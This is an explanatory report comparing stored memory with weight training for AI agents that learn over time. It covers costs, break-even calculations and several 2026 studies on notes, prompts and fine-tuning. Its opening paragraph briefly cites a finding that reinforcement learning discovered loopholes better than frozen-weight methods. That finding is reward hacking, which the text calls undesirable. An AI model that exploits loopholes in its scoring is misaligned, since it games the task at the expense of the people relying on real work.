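Some 2026 experiments favour training. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite one by Fallah and colleagues, in which weight updates beat in-context learning on an adversarial test of instruction following. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites another in which reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes than methods with frozen weights. Finding loopholes is undesirable, but the result suggests that training can reach behaviour that a search over prompts doesn't find.

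In the Continual-ARC puzzles, training also helped with new kinds of puzzle, while stored notes and programs didn't. Lorica (2026) reports in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that in a version where two users shared one learner, the trained model's success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%. Part of this gain came from the model learning to use the harness.

But training doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar tasks. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on household tasks and on simulated science experiments. Models fine-tuned with LoRA on easier tasks often collapsed on harder kinds they hadn't seen. Models that had learned to use retrieved records of past attempts generally did best on the hard tasks.

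Memory tends to work better than training when the job involves local facts and procedures that the agent can reuse, and when the agent has few tasks to learn from. Training is more useful when the agent needs a skill that is hard to put into words and has many scored attempts to learn it from. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the two.

### What a lesson costs

The two routes also differ in speed, cost and how widely a lesson applies.

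| Quantity | Memory | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a lesson takes effect | Usually none after the agent writes it | Minutes to days, including tests |
| Cost of an update | One or a few model calls for a note; hundreds or thousands of attempts for a tested prompt | Many attempts or examples, plus the training and tests |
| Cost of each later use | Searching for the text and reading it | Almost nothing |
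| Capacity | A very large store, but only a small part fits in the context | A fixed number of weights, shared with everything else the model knows |
| Reach | Tasks for which the software loads the lesson | Potentially every reply from that model |

A lesson stored as text can also move to another model, as GEPA's prompts did, but it doesn't always help there. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model performed worse with another model's memory than with no memory. The memory contained the other model's habits and shortcuts as well as knowledge of the task.

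### When training pays for itself

Training costs a lot once, while memory costs a little on every task. Suppose a training run costs T, and reading the stored text costs an extra c per task. After n tasks, the memory has cost n × c. The two totals are equal when n reaches

N = T / c

Training is cheaper if the agent handles more than N tasks, assuming that both methods work equally well and that the company never has to retrain.

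Here is an example with invented round numbers. The food-delivery company's agent reads 5,000 tokens of stored lessons, and it calls the model ten times per conversation, so it reads 50,000 extra tokens each time. At $0.20 per million tokens, c is one cent. If training and testing a new model costs $500, then

N = $500 / $0.01 = 50,000 conversations

At 1,000 conversations a day, the training pays for itself after 50 days. But if the company changes its policies every month and has to retrain each time, it saves only $300 between training runs that cost $500 each, so memory is cheaper.

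N depends heavily on c. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has recently processed, c falls to a tenth of a cent and N rises to 500,000. If the lessons grow to 50,000 tokens at the original price, N falls to 5,000.

Memory can also save computation, so c should be the net cost. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with memory finished in fewer steps. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on classification tasks, stored criticisms cut the tokens that reasoning models spent on thinking by 32% on average. If such savings exceed the cost of reading the notes, c is negative, and training can't achieve lower running costs just by removing the notes. It would also have to save at least as much work as they do.

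Quality can matter more than any of these costs. If the trained agent saves a few cents on reading notes but cancels the wrong order more often, the savings matter little.

### Memory depends on its reader

The best argument for memory is that an agent can learn from a single failure and apply the lesson to the next task, with little computation. If the lesson is wrong, staff can delete it, and the model still has everything it learned in pretraining. Training can rarely match this, even with methods that reduce forgetting.

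However, a note helps only if the frozen model can use it. Hassell and colleagues gave six models the correct answers to a set of practice questions. Each model criticised its own earlier answers, stored the criticisms and read the most relevant ones, along with a summary of general advice, before answering new questions. This raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average, but the effect varied widely. On a task of putting items in order under three conditions, GPT-5 rose from 81.6% to 99.2%, while Llama 4 Scout fell from 38.8% to 34.8%.

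The effect of memory also depended on the task. On questions about highly technical medical claims, three of the models improved and three got worse. Each question depended on facts that the others rarely shared, so criticism of one answer did little to help with the next. Memory helped much more with predicting which films, books or games a person would like, because a few past choices help predict the rest. The researchers attribute part of the variation between models to "suggestibility", their term for how readily a model takes up reasoning placed in its context.

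Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a related process called dreaming. Claude can take notes during a task, then review its records between sessions to reorganise its memory and correct mistakes, all without changing its weights. The review has the benefit of hindsight, whereas during a task Claude has to decide what to record before it knows what will matter later.

*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models kept memory files while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files about battles, items and characters, many of which soon went out of date, and won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5 kept only nine files, containing plans and rules it had tested, and won four badges. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so its shorter notes may explain only part of its success.

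Another result is more informative because it changes the instructions but not the model. According to Lorica, more explicit instructions for using memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of Anthropic's experiments. Some models may therefore be able to benefit from memory but need to be told to read their notes, test their assumptions and save what they have verified.

Dreaming can also correct notes. In the game, Claude had recorded the wrong location for a building and kept following that note. When it later compared the note with the original record, it found the error, rewrote the note and got past that point. However, this review adds to the computation that memory requires, even when no user is waiting.

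How the notes are organised also matters. Lorica reports that, on questions about company mergers that required facts from several documents, agents met 87% of the grading criteria with a structured wiki and 73% with search alone. A wiki is less useful when one document contains the whole answer, and it can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Training can build skills that written notes could not practically convey. A page of advice would hardly have turned a general-purpose model into Goedel-Prover-V2, which specialises in writing proofs. But the same training almost eliminated the model's ability to call tools, and this kind of loss is the main argument against training.

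Trained skills don't have to be retrieved, either, so a model that has learned to check the details of a request can do so even when the request looks unlike any earlier one.

Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment shows why both kinds of learning can be useful. With records of earlier tasks in the context, the agents spent less time looking up how their surroundings worked, but they also skipped checks that each new task required. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. In one sequence, all 16 attempts at the final task skipped the query and failed, although other attempts that did run queries failed too.

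Adding GRPO restored many of these checks without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. In one task, the agent had to split an electricity bill among housemates and send payment requests. With memory alone, the agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and inspected the result after its last change in 6% of the 16. With memory and GRPO, it succeeded in all 16 and inspected the result in 44%.

On average, the combination helped less than this example suggests. It scored 51.6%, compared with 49.4% for the best memory alone, and did worse at file management. GRPO improved the average score with all four ways of choosing which records to keep. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for a version that also stored failed attempts and stopped adding records once its memory was full.

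### Choosing where each lesson goes

An agent can store a lasting change in the model's weights, the text in its context, its external memory, its control code or its tools. The best place depends on the lesson. A new refund policy belongs in text, which staff can replace the next day. A calculation that the agent performs in every conversation can become a tool. Checking a result before submitting it is useful in almost any task, so it may be worth training into the weights.

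Agents that learn over long periods will probably use both memory and training. Text memory alone may not be enough, because models have trouble combining many interrelated details in their context. Training on ordinary conversations is also difficult, because it is often unclear what the agent should have done.

### Training a model to use its notes

One way to combine the two is to keep the facts in notes and train the model to use them well. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) tests this approach. Engram has a commercial interest in showing that training helps, because it sells in this area and, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, plans to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

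Engram used three collections of workplace material: the files of an invented law firm, data from an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's own internal documents. The law firm's files alone contain about 100 million tokens. A separate agent, using Claude models, wrote notes on each collection. The agent under test could read the notes and the original files but never wrote notes. GEPA had already optimised the tested agent's prompt, so training had to improve on a fairly strong starting point.

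The researchers then trained the agent's model with GRPO, using add-on weights. They used Qwen 3.8 27B for the law firm and the internal documents, and GLM-5.3-Flash for the business data. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for using too much computation. The notes, files and prompt stayed the same during training, and the test questions were separate from the training tasks.

Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model using the same notes. The trained models also beat larger commercial models that had the notes. It helps the agent to know when to trust a note and when to open the original file. In one illustrative example, a new engineer asks which set-up instructions to follow, and the agent uses the notes to find the current document, then reads it in full to get the exact commands.

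A model trained on the first version of the notes still did better than an untrained one after edits to the notes amounting to 23 million tokens. This suggests that it had learned general ways of using notes, so a company could update its facts without retraining each time. But the test questions concerned the same workplaces, so the gains don't show whether training damaged the model's other abilities.

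Engram estimates that training cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes and paid for itself within days. The payback estimate compares the trained model with more expensive commercial models of similar accuracy. It differs from the break-even point in the earlier formula because the trained agent still has to read its notes. A company with few queries would take longer to recover the cost.

### Updating prompts and weights in turn

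Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) present Fast-Slow Training in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. Their method updates prompts and weights together, using prompts for fast learning and weights for slow learning. Although their team includes GEPA's lead author, they write that prompts alone typically can't match the gains from training.

In each cycle, GEPA improves a set of four or eight prompts for the current model, and reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps. Training divides the attempts at each problem equally among the prompts and compares all the attempts with one another, so the model learns from differences between the prompts as well as from chance differences between attempts.

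The researchers compared the combined method with reinforcement learning alone on mathematics, fact checking and predicting the output of computer code, mostly with Qwen3-8B. The combined method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many training steps on the code and fact-checking tasks, and in about 70% as many on mathematics. Its maximum scores, estimated by fitting a curve to each run, were also higher: 47.4% versus 43.0% on code, 49.2% versus 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% versus 17.3% on fact checking.

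The prompts supplied some of what the task required, so the weights had to change less. At equal accuracy, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower. This may reduce forgetting, but KL divergence is an unreliable guide to it, and models trained with the two methods scored about the same on a range of other benchmarks.

The evidence that models trained with the combined method could still learn new tasks is stronger. A model first trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning fell to almost 0% within 40 steps of starting to train on fact checking, and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics with the combined method did almost as well on fact checking as one with no earlier training. In another test, which changed the task every 200 steps, reinforcement learning gained only 2.6 points on code prediction when it followed fact checking, while the combined method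 gained 21.3.

### Letting the original model have the last word

A fine-tuned model may be good at its special task but have lost other abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes a remedy that takes no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the question. The original model then reads the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

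The researchers tested 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning for mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 points on average. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Following instructions, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
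| Programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Following instructions, programming models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Replying about a meal in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising that a request isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

On average, using both models kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the general ability lost during fine-tuning. A second look at the question doesn't explain these results. When the original model was given its own first answer, its nutrition estimates for English descriptions didn't improve. When the fine-tuned model was given its own answer, it still failed to recognise requests unrelated to food.

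The last two tests in the table account for much of the 33.2-point average loss. Without them, the average is about 24 points. Those two tests also measure how a model responds to a request more than what it knows. A model that replies to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate may have learned to answer every prompt that way without losing its understanding of English.

The method works around forgetting but doesn't repair it, because the fine-tuned weights stay the same. It also needs two models for every reply, and the extra computation would add up quickly in an agent that takes many steps. The original model also has to make good use of the answer it reads. In mathematics, a small original model often returned only the final result and ignored instructions about how to present it, while a larger one did this much less often.
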